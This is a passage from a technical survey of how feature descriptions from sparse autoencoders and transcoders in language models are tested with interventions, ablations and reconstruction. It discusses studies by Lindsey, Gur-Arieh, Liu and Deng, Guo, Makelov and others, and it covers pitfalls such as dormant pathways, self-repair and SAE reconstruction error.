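This formula leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Some experiments instead give the model the SAE's reconstruction with one feature removed. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this method also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect is partly due to the SAE's errors.

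Interventions are a good check on ordinary descriptions because they use evidence that the explainer model never had. A detection test uses new text, but a coincidence in the corpus can mislead the explainer and the scorer in the same way. For instance, text about Texas tends to mention oil, cattle and Dallas, so a feature for any of these could look like a Texas feature. In an intervention, the researchers set the activation themselves and measure the output. Lindsey and colleagues also settled on their labels before measuring any effects.

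They also suppressed the "Dallas" features, which made the Texas features less active but hardly changed a group labelled "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing a group labelled "capital" made the "say a capital" features less active but hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such specific mistakes.

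The Texas case shows that a label can pass this kind of test, but not how often labels do. People wrote the labels, and each one covered a group of features. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the model's neurons do. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Swaps that replaced Texas with a place other than a US state also needed a stronger intervention. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have since re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the findings.

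### Neurons chosen by their descriptions

The first large test of this kind on machine-written descriptions gave much worse results. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons with *interchange interventions*, a form of swapping. In the example from the first section, the intervention replaces a neuron's value on "The year after 2023 is" with its value from "The year after 2000 is", which should change the answer to 2001. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model gives the answer to the prompt that supplied the value.

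The year example only illustrates the method. The real tasks were converting units, comparing numbers, putting verbs in the past tense and naming a country's capital. They depended on four concepts (numbers, verbs, times and locations) that covered about 80,000 of the descriptions. Because a single neuron has so little influence, Huang and colleagues changed groups of them, from 1% of a layer's neurons up to all of them. They chose the groups in three ways:

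- by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked the neurons to the concept;
- by how selectively the neurons were active on the concept's tokens in the test prompts;
- at random.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones, while neurons chosen by activation did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. The only exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by description did better than random ones but still far worse than those chosen by activation.

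The neurons' activity was a good guide to their effects, but the descriptions did not preserve that information. This fits with the finding, in the section on prediction tests, that even the highest-scoring of these descriptions missed half of their neurons' activity. However, the comparison favoured the activation ranking, which used the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 had worked from other text.

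In 2023, Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. SAE features were supposed to be better units for intervention, so this result is mostly of historical interest. But low scores on FADE's faithfulness measure suggest that features still have descriptions that don't predict their effects.

### Scoring a description of an effect

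Huang and colleagues needed a task with a known right answer for each concept, which isn't practical for millions of features. Paulo and colleagues proposed *intervention scoring*, which works on ordinary text. If a description of an effect is right, it should seem more likely to someone who has read text produced under the intervention than to someone who has read normal text. The score is

$$S = \text{average of } \ln p(\text{description} \mid \text{changed text}) - \text{average of } \ln p(\text{description} \mid \text{normal text})$$

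where a scorer model supplies the probabilities $p$. To get them, the researchers give it a passage followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and measure how likely it finds the description as the missing words. Suppose it gives "fruit" a probability of 2% after a changed passage and 0.5% after a normal one. The score for that pair is ln(0.02/0.005), or about 1.4.

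A strong enough intervention makes any feature easy to describe, because the model will repeat the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed intervention strength, measured by how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities (the KL divergence). They adjust the intervention on each feature until the divergence is within 10% of a target.

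They tried this on SAE features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they collected 40 passages in which it was active and cut each passage off at the first token where the feature was active. They gave ten passages to the explainer model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the tokens whose probability rose most when the feature was strengthened. Gemma continued the other 30 for up to eight tokens, with and without the intervention, and a version of the same Llama model scored the results.

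In layer 32, descriptions scored higher when paired with their own features than with the wrong ones. SAE features also scored higher than random directions. Scores were low in early layers and rose in later ones, probably because later features are closer to the output.

The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were harder to describe from their input were, on average, slightly easier to describe from their effect. The feature for words about reputation, mentioned in the first section, is an example. Its ordinary description scored only 0.6 on detection, where guessing gets about 0.5. A low detection or fuzzing score can therefore mean that the explainer model described the feature's input when its effect would have been easier to describe.

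The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary descriptions predict a feature's effects, because it used intervention to score only the descriptions written from a feature's output. Each feature also had a description written from its input, but that one was scored by fuzzing instead.

### Descriptions written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, did give both tests to every description. They compared three ways to write one:

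- from the feature's top-activating examples, which is the standard method;
- from its promoted and suppressed tokens, 50 of each;
- from the tokens whose scores changed most when they held the feature at a high value on 32 random pieces of text.

They also combined the methods, either by giving the explainer model all the raw evidence at once or by joining the finished descriptions together.

For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

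In the output test, the researchers gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it continue each one with the feature strengthened to four different levels, which produced 12 texts. They did the same with two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then read the description and chose which of the three sets of texts matched it best, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

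They tested 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Descriptions written from activating text did better on the input test, and those written from output evidence generally did better on the output test. The gaps varied widely, and the largest were 15 to 30 points.

This is partly a result of the design, since a description written from the effects of strengthening a feature has an advantage in a test that strengthens the feature again. But people often use ordinary descriptions to choose features for steering, and the test is a fair measure of how well that will work.

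The combined descriptions are more informative, because they had to do well on both tests. For Gemma-2, they scored 6% to 10% higher than the best single method on each test. Output evidence therefore improved predictions of when a feature is active, even though the explainer already had the activating examples. The one clear exception was a set of neuron descriptions that their makers had selected for high simulation scores, which still scored best on the input test.

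Even the best descriptions often failed the output test. They passed about 66% of the time for SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and only 45% to 50% of the time for units in the layers' blocks of neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that those blocks change the running total gradually, so one feature has less influence there. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

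Researchers can also use output evidence to describe features that have no activating examples. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features were "dead", meaning inactive on every text in the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts based on their output descriptions and the tokens they most affected. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, as did 9% of the others. Nearly three-quarters of the features that activated did so on a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one of these tokens. Each feature was tested on about 1,600 prompts, so chance may explain some of the activations, but many of these features clearly can activate.

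### One feature with three possible descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of a feature that has different meanings on its two sides. It is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it makes the model produce words about war. These are the descriptions that each kind of evidence would support:

| Evidence | Description | A false prediction it would lead to |
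|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | "competition in business and finance" | Steering will make the model write about companies and markets. |
| Promoted tokens | "war" | The feature will be active on a history of the Second World War. |
| Both together | "in text about business or social rivalry, makes 'war' a more likely next word" | None from the evidence above. |

The third description makes sense of the other two, since English has expressions like "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". If a dashboard showed this description, an auditor who searched for "war" to find features related to military violence would know to leave this one out. Someone who wanted the model to discuss market competition would also know not to strengthen it.

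However, neither kind of evidence directly tests the combined description's claim that the feature raises the probability of "war" *in* text about rivalry. The list of promoted tokens ignores context, and a prompt like "I think" has nothing to do with business. A direct test would ablate the feature on a sentence such as "The two airlines are fighting a price", which should lower the probability of "war" if the description is right. If it didn't, the feature might have its effect only when researchers push it far above its normal level.

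### What the weights predict

Liu and Deng ran tests much like this on a large scale, using Gemma-2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made predictions from the weights of the SAE and the model, without any text or explainer model, and checked those predictions with ablation.

Their method makes several comparisons for each feature. One compares the weights that switch the feature on with the model's representation of each input token, to show which tokens should activate it. Another compares the direction the feature adds with the output layer, which gives the usual list of promoted tokens. They call a feature *semantic* if the tokens in such a list clearly belong together. They judge this by whether the top ten tokens are spelled alike, whether the model represents them similarly, and whether the feature's influence is concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in Gemma-2 9B, for example,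 promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

On average, about a quarter of the features in each Gemma model had coherent promoted tokens. The trend across layers is more informative, because that share depends on Liu and Deng's cut-offs, which they took from the median feature in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. In Llama, almost no features in the first layers had coherent promoted tokens, but over half did in the last layer. Coherent lists of *input* tokens showed the opposite trend, nearly disappearing after the first third of the model. A description of an early Llama feature based on promoted tokens will therefore usually be meaningless, though the feature's input tokens may be easy to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that descriptions based on promoted tokens did worse on the output test in early layers.

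To check that the promoted tokens reflected real effects, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per layer in the two larger models. They ablated each feature on the prompt where it was most active and measured the change in the score of its top promoted token. For comparison, they ablated a feature with no coherent promoted tokens that was active in the same place and contributed a vector of similar size. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. If the other tokens' scores stayed the same, a change of 0.8 would multiply or divide the token's odds by about 2.2, while a change of 0.1 would shift them by about a tenth.

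These effects are large, and the features were at natural activation levels rather than artificially high ones. But each feature was tested on the prompts where it was most active, and most of a feature's activity is much weaker, as the section on dashboards explains.

Some features have effects that no list of tokens could describe. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, works by comparing a *query* from one token with a *key* from each earlier token, and copying more information where the two match. A feature can change either of these without promoting any particular word. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next layer to find features that should strongly affect its attention, then ablated them on the prompts where they were most active:

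| Predicted role of the feature | Median effect compared with a matched feature | Share of pairs in which it had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Focuses a token's query on a few targets | 43 to 2,161 times as large | 93% to 100% |
| Attracts attention through a token's key | 9 to 37 times as large | 88% to 98% |

(The ranges cover different models and layers.)

An ordinary description might correctly say, for example, that such a feature is active on opening brackets, without mentioning that it helps later tokens attend to the bracket. Output-centric descriptions that rely on promoted tokens would miss this too. Ablation showed that the features affect attention as predicted, but it did not show what purpose that attention serves.

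### Whether the effect is the same every time

A short description like "promotes words about cold" implies that the feature has much the same effect wherever it is active. The effect can vary even when the feature always adds the same direction, because later layers process that direction together with information from the surrounding text.

Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and activating a feature for "green" instead changed the model's prediction for the last word. The same intervention at any other token did not.

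Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how common this kind of variation is. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, ablates one feature in up to 64 different contexts and records how the scores of all tokens change each time. It then scales each set of changes to the same length, so that only the direction counts, and compares them. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are these scaled changes, the main measure is their average similarity over all pairs:

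$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if the feature always has the same effect and close to 0 if the effects are unrelated. It can also be low when the effects follow a simple pattern. For example, if the effects in four of eight contexts point in one direction and the other four point in exactly the opposite direction, $C$ is about −0.14, although all eight lie on one line. So the method next checks for opposite effects, several distinct clusters, and effects that vary in only a few dimensions.

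The study used three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 features, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. It compared features with two kinds of role, which Hoang and colleagues name after terms in programming. *Value-like* features carry particular information, such as the country a city is in. Hoang and colleagues looked for features that could change the model's answer about a city's country without changing other facts about the city. *Pointer-like* features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. To find them, Hoang and colleagues used four tasks:

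- copying the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words;
- giving the label that a prompt assigns to certain words;
- applying a rule about invented terms, such as "Every storpist is a stopin";
- translating words in the format the prompt sets out, which also depends on vocabulary the model already knows.

They kept the features that were active in at least 90% of the examples the model got right, and in nearly all versions of the task.

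On the labelling task, removing nine of these pointer-like features together from one SAE reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Across all tasks and SAEs, removing the pointer-like features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points, always more than the average drop from removing features with similar activity.

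But few features of either kind had one consistent effect:

| Features | Number analysed | Same direction every time | Varied in only a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, three SAEs together | 239 | 3 | 3 (1%) |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

(The 239 includes repeats, because some features were useful in more than one task.)

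Only 28 of the 10,871 features, or about 0.3%, had the same effect every time. Most of the rest had effects that were either too spread out to summarise or fitted none of the patterns.

A pointer-like feature can have a faithful description even if it promotes different tokens in different prompts. A feature that helps the model copy a word, for example, should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Its function is the same in both, so "helps copy the word that came next last time" could be a faithful description, but a list of promoted tokens could not. The standard output tests would probably miss this function too, because they check whether a topic appears more often in the text.

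The value-like features are harder to reconcile with short descriptions, because one would expect a feature labelled "France" to have the same effect each time. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing it might make another country more likely in one sentence and another language more likely in the next. Both effects loosely fit the label, but someone steering with the feature could get side effects that the label doesn't mention.

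The test is also so strict that some of the variation it finds may not matter. It counts any effect larger than numerical zero, and scaling gives tiny effects the same weight as large ones. A feature with a strong, consistent effect in ten contexts and negligible effects in 50 others could therefore look inconsistent.

This strictness helps to explain why Hoang and colleagues found so little consistency while Liu and Deng's predictions nearly always held. Liu and Deng measured one token in one prompt per feature, whereas Hoang and colleagues compared changes to the whole vocabulary across many prompts. If the same boost to "war" makes up a third of the squared length of every effect, and the rest varies without any pattern, the feature raises "war" every time, as described, but $C$ is only about 0.33. A useful test of a description would measure both whether the predicted change happens in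 each context and how much else changes with it.

The results come from one layer of one small model, and from features that Hoang and colleagues selected for particular tasks. Larger models may behave differently. Even a consistent effect doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature that way, because an intervention can create a route to the output that the model doesn't otherwise use.

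### How often input and output disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the most direct estimate by manually comparing two descriptions of each of 100 randomly sampled Gemma-2 features. One description was based on texts that activate the feature, and the other on tokens the feature promotes.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| About different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
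| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Descriptions based on input evidence and output evidence differed noticeably for 59% of the features, although most of these pairs were compatible. One feature had the input description "References to political events and milestones" and an output description about days, weeks and months. A feature that helps the model give the dates of political events would fit both.

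With a sample of 100, the share with no clear relation could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. Parkhamchuk and Payne's estimate that about 15% of features are output-centric falls in that range but measures something different, since some output-centric features may have accurate input descriptions.

The 13% covers only descriptions that passed both the input test and the output test, so it is also not a rate for features in general. Even the best method failed the output test for about a third of residual-stream features and at least half of the others, so this filter would have removed many features. An input description is most likely to be wrong about the effect of those removed features.

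Some descriptions probably also passed the tests by luck. An uninformative description would pass the input test about half the time and the output test a third of the time, so it would pass both about one time in six. The paper's example of two unrelated descriptions of a feature pairs "Mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events, particularly in various contexts" with one about self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. Both are so vague that the explainer model may have failed twice to describe the feature, which may not have two different roles.

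## Mathematical results and counterexamples: what activations and interventions can establish

Many features have an effect that doesn't match the text that activates them. Guo and colleagues proved that a larger corpus or a better explainer model, however good, may not solve this problem, because a model's activations and outputs on ordinary text generally don't determine what will happen when someone changes a feature.

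### Two models that agree on every text

Suppose that a model's activation consists of only two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and that $v$ is 0 on every ordinary text. One feature is active when $u$ is high, and strengthening it by one unit adds 1 to both numbers. Here are two rules that the later layers might use to compute the score of some answer:

| Rule for the score | Ordinary text with activation (1, 0) | Ordinary text with activation (3, 0) | The (3, 0) text after strengthening the feature, now (4, 1) |
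|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $u - 5v$ | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The two rules give the same score on every ordinary text, so any statistic calculated from activations and scores is also the same. Under both rules, the feature's activity goes up with the score. But strengthening the feature raises the score by 1 under one rule and lowers it by 4 under the other. Replacing the −5 with any number $t$ gives the rule $u + tv$, under which the score changes by $1 + t$, so the change can be any number.

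Guo and colleagues prove the general version. They look at an intervention's *first-order effect*, which is the change in output if the model keeps responding at the rate it does at its current activation. That rate is the gradient, $\nabla F$. If $\Delta$ is the change that the intervention makes to the activation, the first-order effect is the average over prompts of

$$\Delta \cdot \nabla F$$

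The proposition concerns the span of the differences between all the activations that ordinary text produces. If the average change $\Delta$ lies even partly outside that span, the ordinary data are compatible with every possible first-order effect, positive or negative. The proof works like the table, by adding a term to the model's rule that is zero on all ordinary activations and can have any slope elsewhere.

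The result applies to any statistic that researchers can calculate from activations and outputs alone, including correlations, rank tests and differences between group averages. A standard description is based on even less evidence, because the explainer model gets the activations but not the outputs. The explainer may well guess a feature's effect correctly, but the activations it was given can't confirm the guess.

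The proposition assumes that nothing else is known about the later layers, but anyone with the model's weights can calculate the gradient or run the intervention. It also doesn't apply if ordinary activations vary in every direction, which they might over a large enough corpus. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven activations can differ from one another in at most ten independent directions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering change fell outside those directions, though a larger sample would leave less room for this problem.

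### Three reasons why a correlation mispredicts an effect

More data would not remove every error. A common way to predict an effect from ordinary data is a linear probe, which here is a straight line fitted to a feature's activation and the model's output. Multiplying the slope by the size of a planned change gives a predicted effect. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the first-order effect is made up of exactly three terms, and they give a small example of each:

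- *The Stein residual* comes from curvature. Suppose the activation $x$ is −1 on one text and 1 on another, and the output is $x^3$. A line through the two points has a slope of 1, but at both points the output is changing at a rate of 3.
- *The omitted-variable term* comes from things that vary along with the feature. If two numbers always rise together and only one affects the output, a probe on the other will predict an effect of 1 where the real effect is 0.
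- *The edit–gradient covariance* arises when an intervention changes the activation most on the texts where the model is most sensitive. Suppose $x$ is 0 on one text and 2 on another, and the output is $x^2/4$. For an ablation, the probe predicts an average fall of 0.5, but the first-order effect is a fall of 1.

In the last example, ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one text and leaves it at 0 on the other, so the real average fall is 0.5 and the probe is right. The gradient overstates the fall because the output changes more slowly as $x$ approaches zero. First-order effects are reliable only for small changes, so Guo and colleagues also compared them with real interventions.

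### How the predictions did on real models

They used four language models, each with one SAE, and tasks such as naming capitals, continuing a pattern and adding numbers. For single-feature ablations that changed the output, they checked how often each method had predicted the right direction:

| Model | Gradient | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
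| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe scored below chance, mostly because it often predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. It used only the feature's activity on the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was active only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all the tokens are a fairer comparison. They nearly always predicted a direction, but still disagreed with the gradient for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of probe. For the two Gemma models, the figure was close to half.

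The gradient's advantage shrinks as interventions get stronger. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the gradient could identify the candidate feature with the largest steering response. It succeeded in all 28 when the steering was weak, in 16 when the strength matched the feature's highest observed activation, and in 5 at five times that strength. Random choice would succeed in about 3.

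The "Turkish" example in the first section comes from this study. The gradient closely estimated the effect of removing each feature. In the study's standardised units, the estimated effect was 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the 23rd-ranked one, while the actual effects were 0.015 and 0.201.

Guo and colleagues set their rule for choosing this example after the fact. The rule only allowed cases where the features chosen by gradient had a larger effect than those chosen by association, and only one combination of model and task qualified. Even for that combination, on a related prompt about Italy, the gradient predicted that removing either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both removals made it less likely.

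### An effect through a route the model doesn't use

Running the intervention avoids the need to predict its effect, but the effect can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can change the output through a *dormant pathway*, a route that could affect the output but that the model doesn't use on the texts being studied.

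Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a version with two numbers in *Whose Effect Is It?* For example, suppose the activation is $(u, v)$, where $u$ is 1 on positive film reviews and 0 on negative ones, and $v$ is always 0. The later layers output $v$, regardless of $u$. Copying the whole activation from a positive review into a negative one changes (0, 0) to (1, 0), but the output stays at 0.

Now suppose that a researcher copies only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two reviews differ by (1, 0), and the amount of this difference that lies along $d$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The researcher therefore adds

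$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and the output rises from 0 to ½. The diagonal direction picks up the difference in $u$, which has no effect, and turns half of it into a change in $v$, which never varies on its own.

An SAE feature with this direction would do well on most of the tests described so far. It would be active on positive reviews and inactive on negative ones, so the description "positive reviews" would get a high detection score. Strengthening it would raise the output, and ablating it on a positive review would lower the output from 0 to −½. But without intervention, this part of the model gives the same output for both kinds of review, so if the full model can distinguish them, it does so somewhere else.

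Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary", and it uses the order of the names to work this out. They trained a direction in one layer's neurons so that copying it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would push the model towards "John". They then compared it with copying other parts of the same layer:

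| Part copied | Average fall in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% (the preference grew slightly) |
| The trained direction without the part that has no effect on the layer's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that has no effect on the layer's output | 0% |

Removing a part of the direction that can't affect the output removed most of the effect. This should have made little difference if the model itself used the direction to represent the order of the names. The same is true of the diagonal example, where removing $u$ from the direction would leave only $v$, which is the same on every review.

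Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition also classifies intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already noted in their 2023 paper that a different choice of coordinates would make the suspect direction in their small example look like the real one. They added that doing this in a real model would mean mixing activations from separate components.

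Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a check that doesn't require settling the argument, which is to compare the effect of copying part of the activation with the effect of copying all of it. Copying the whole activation involves no training or choice of direction, so it shows what the model itself passes on at that point. To a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the film example, the diagonal contributes ½ and the direction at right angles to it contributes −½, for a total of 0.

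They found that directions trained to produce a particular answer had larger effects than the whole activation at most of the places they tested. When they trained the directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success has some excess. It reduced the model's preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for copying the whole activation at that point. (A figure above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name.)

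SAE training doesn't reward an effect on the output, so an SAE is less likely to find such directions than a method that does. But a researcher who steers with hundreds of features and keeps the one with the largest effect is also selecting for an effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the effects of SAE features don't have to add up to the whole in the same way, but that copying the whole activation is still the right comparison.

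An intervention can also seem to do nothing in the contexts researchers test but change behaviour in others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this a dormant behavioural change and recommends testing interventions in different contexts.

### Features that the model can do without

Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose two features both represent Texas, and a later layer gives the answer "Austin" if either is active. Removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would change the answer.

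In that example the spare feature is active all along, but sometimes other parts of the model change what they do only after a component is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after removing single attention heads, the units that make up those layers, across the whole range of training text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and varied from head to head.

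*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each ablation as a change of a particular size. Setting a direction to zero and setting it to its average value change the activation by different amounts, and some changes take the activation outside its natural range. Two researchers who both report that they "removed" a feature may therefore have run quite different tests.

An ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence against a description. Removing several similar features together is a better test, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed whole groups of features in the Dallas example.

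### The part of the activation that the SAE misses

An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, and its errors can distort an intervention. Suppose the real activation is (10, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (9, 2), so the error is (1, 2). We want to remove a feature that contributes (2, 0), and the model's output is the sum of the activation's two coordinates.

| Activation given to the later layers | Output | Change |
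|---|---|---|
| The real one, (10, 4) | 14 | |
| The SAE's version with nothing removed, (9, 2) | 11 | −3 |
| The SAE's version without the feature, (7, 2) | 9 | −5 |
| The real one without the feature, (8, 4) | 12 | −2 |

A researcher who used the SAE's version would measure a fall of 5, but the feature accounts for only 2 of it. The other 3 would appear even if the researcher removed nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error in place:

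$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the real activation, $z$ is the list of feature activations before the edit, $z'$ is the list after it, and $D$ holds the features' directions. For a single feature, this is the formula in the section on intervention tests. If the researcher changes nothing, $z' = z$ and the model runs exactly as it would without the edit.

This edit measures the effect of the feature's own direction, but it can still produce an activation that no text would produce, especially if the change is large or involves features that are never active together. The edit can also make redundancy harder to detect. If the SAE captured only part of how the model represents Texas, the edit leaves the rest in the error, where later layers can still use it.

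### Removing features that stand for one word

There is little doubt about how to describe a feature that is active on a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such features to test whether an accurate description of a feature's input is also informative about its effect. For the ablations, they chose features whose direction closely matched the model's representation of one particular token. They subtracted each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and measured the change in that token's score as the next token. For comparison, they did the same with other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

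Cho and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and SAE, with 208 layers in total. In 178 of them, the matching token's score fell significantly more than in the comparison. The selection method could explain some of this, because a direction that resembles a token is likely to affect that token's score. They therefore also compared the single-token features with features that matched a token's representation equally well, and the single-token features still had a larger effect in eight of nine cases.

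The effects were much larger near the output. In Gemma-2-2B, with one set of SAEs, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing features in early layers did more to disrupt the layers that followed.

A statistically significant fall in score can still make little difference. Cho and colleagues also ranked every token by its score at the layer where they removed the feature, and counted how often the matching token's rank number no more than doubled. They call this recovery.

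| SAE family | Model | Layers with a significant fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemmaScope | Gemma-2-2B | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-2-9B | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| GemmaScope | Gemma-3-1B | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-3-1B | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| LlamaScope | Llama-3.1-8B | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| LlamaScope | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28 of 32 | 96% |

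With the LlamaScope SAEs, removing the feature nearly always detectably lowered the token's score, but the token kept roughly the same rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues conclude that these features are locally redundant, meaning that other features compensate when one is removed.

"Recovery" is a slightly misleading word for this because the measurement comes from the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer can compensate, so it isn't the kind of repair that McGrath and colleagues found. The rest of the activation may already contain the same information about the token, or the feature may have contributed too little to matter. The criterion is also loose for unlikely tokens, since a token that falls from 1,000th place to 2,000th still counts as recovered.

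It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to the SAEs, because the LlamaScope results in the table come from different models than the others. The two Gemma-3-1B rows are better evidence because they compare two SAE families on the same model. Recovery was 91% with one and 68% with the other. Two features in different SAEs could both be accurately described as "Paris", even if removing one changed the model's ranking far more than removing the other.

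### Grading the evidence for one description

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each claim separately, as weak, moderate or stronger. One description from the section on intervention tests reads "in text about business or social rivalry, makes 'war' a more likely next word". It contains an activation claim and an effect claim, so under this scheme each needs its own evidence.

| Grade | Active on text about business or social rivalry | Makes "war" more likely there |
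|---|---|---|
| Weak | The top-activating examples are about rivalry. | Strengthening the feature produces words about war, but nobody has run suitable controls. |
| Moderate | The description correctly predicts activity on new texts, some about rivalry and some not. | Ablating the feature after "The two airlines are fighting a price" lowers the probability of "war". |
| Stronger | The description also works on near misses, such as companies cooperating or armies fighting, and distinguishes this feature from others that respond to competition. | The ablation still works with the SAE's error kept in place and has no such effect in a matched sentence without rivalry. Copying the whole activation between the two sentences also changes the probability of "war", so the model normally passes this information on here. |

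So far the evidence for the effect claim is weak, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered the feature only on prompts unrelated to business. If ablating the feature failed to lower the probability of "war" in the airline sentence, the description might still be right, because the model could have several features that lead to "price war". An investigator should ablate those features together before rejecting the description.

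## Reconstruction tests: descriptions written directly from a model's activations

Explainer models usually work from evidence collected by other software, such as top-activating texts or lists of promoted tokens. As earlier sections show, the choice of evidence can make a description wrong. Some newer methods instead give a language model the activation itself, or a feature's direction, and have the model describe it without any example texts.

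It is hard to know whether a description written directly from a model's activations is right. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, rely on a reconstruction test. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. An independent project by Chalnev, published in March 2026, used the same kind of test. The three simpler methods described first below have no such test.

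### Putting a feature into a prompt

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", but replaced its activation for "X" with the direction of an SAE feature. The model then completed the answer as if the feature were a word. This method, which they call self-explanation, doesn't need a corpus or a larger explainer model.

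The results depend heavily on the strength of the replacement. If it is too weak, the model gives contradictory answers, and if it is too strong, the answers are so general that they fit almost any word. Kharlapenko and colleagues hand-checked 100 features for which a judge model had found that self-explanation disagreed with Neuronpedia's description. By their stricter criteria, only self-explanation was right for 20 features and only Neuronpedia was right for 21. Neuronpedia's descriptions were a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from just a few examples.

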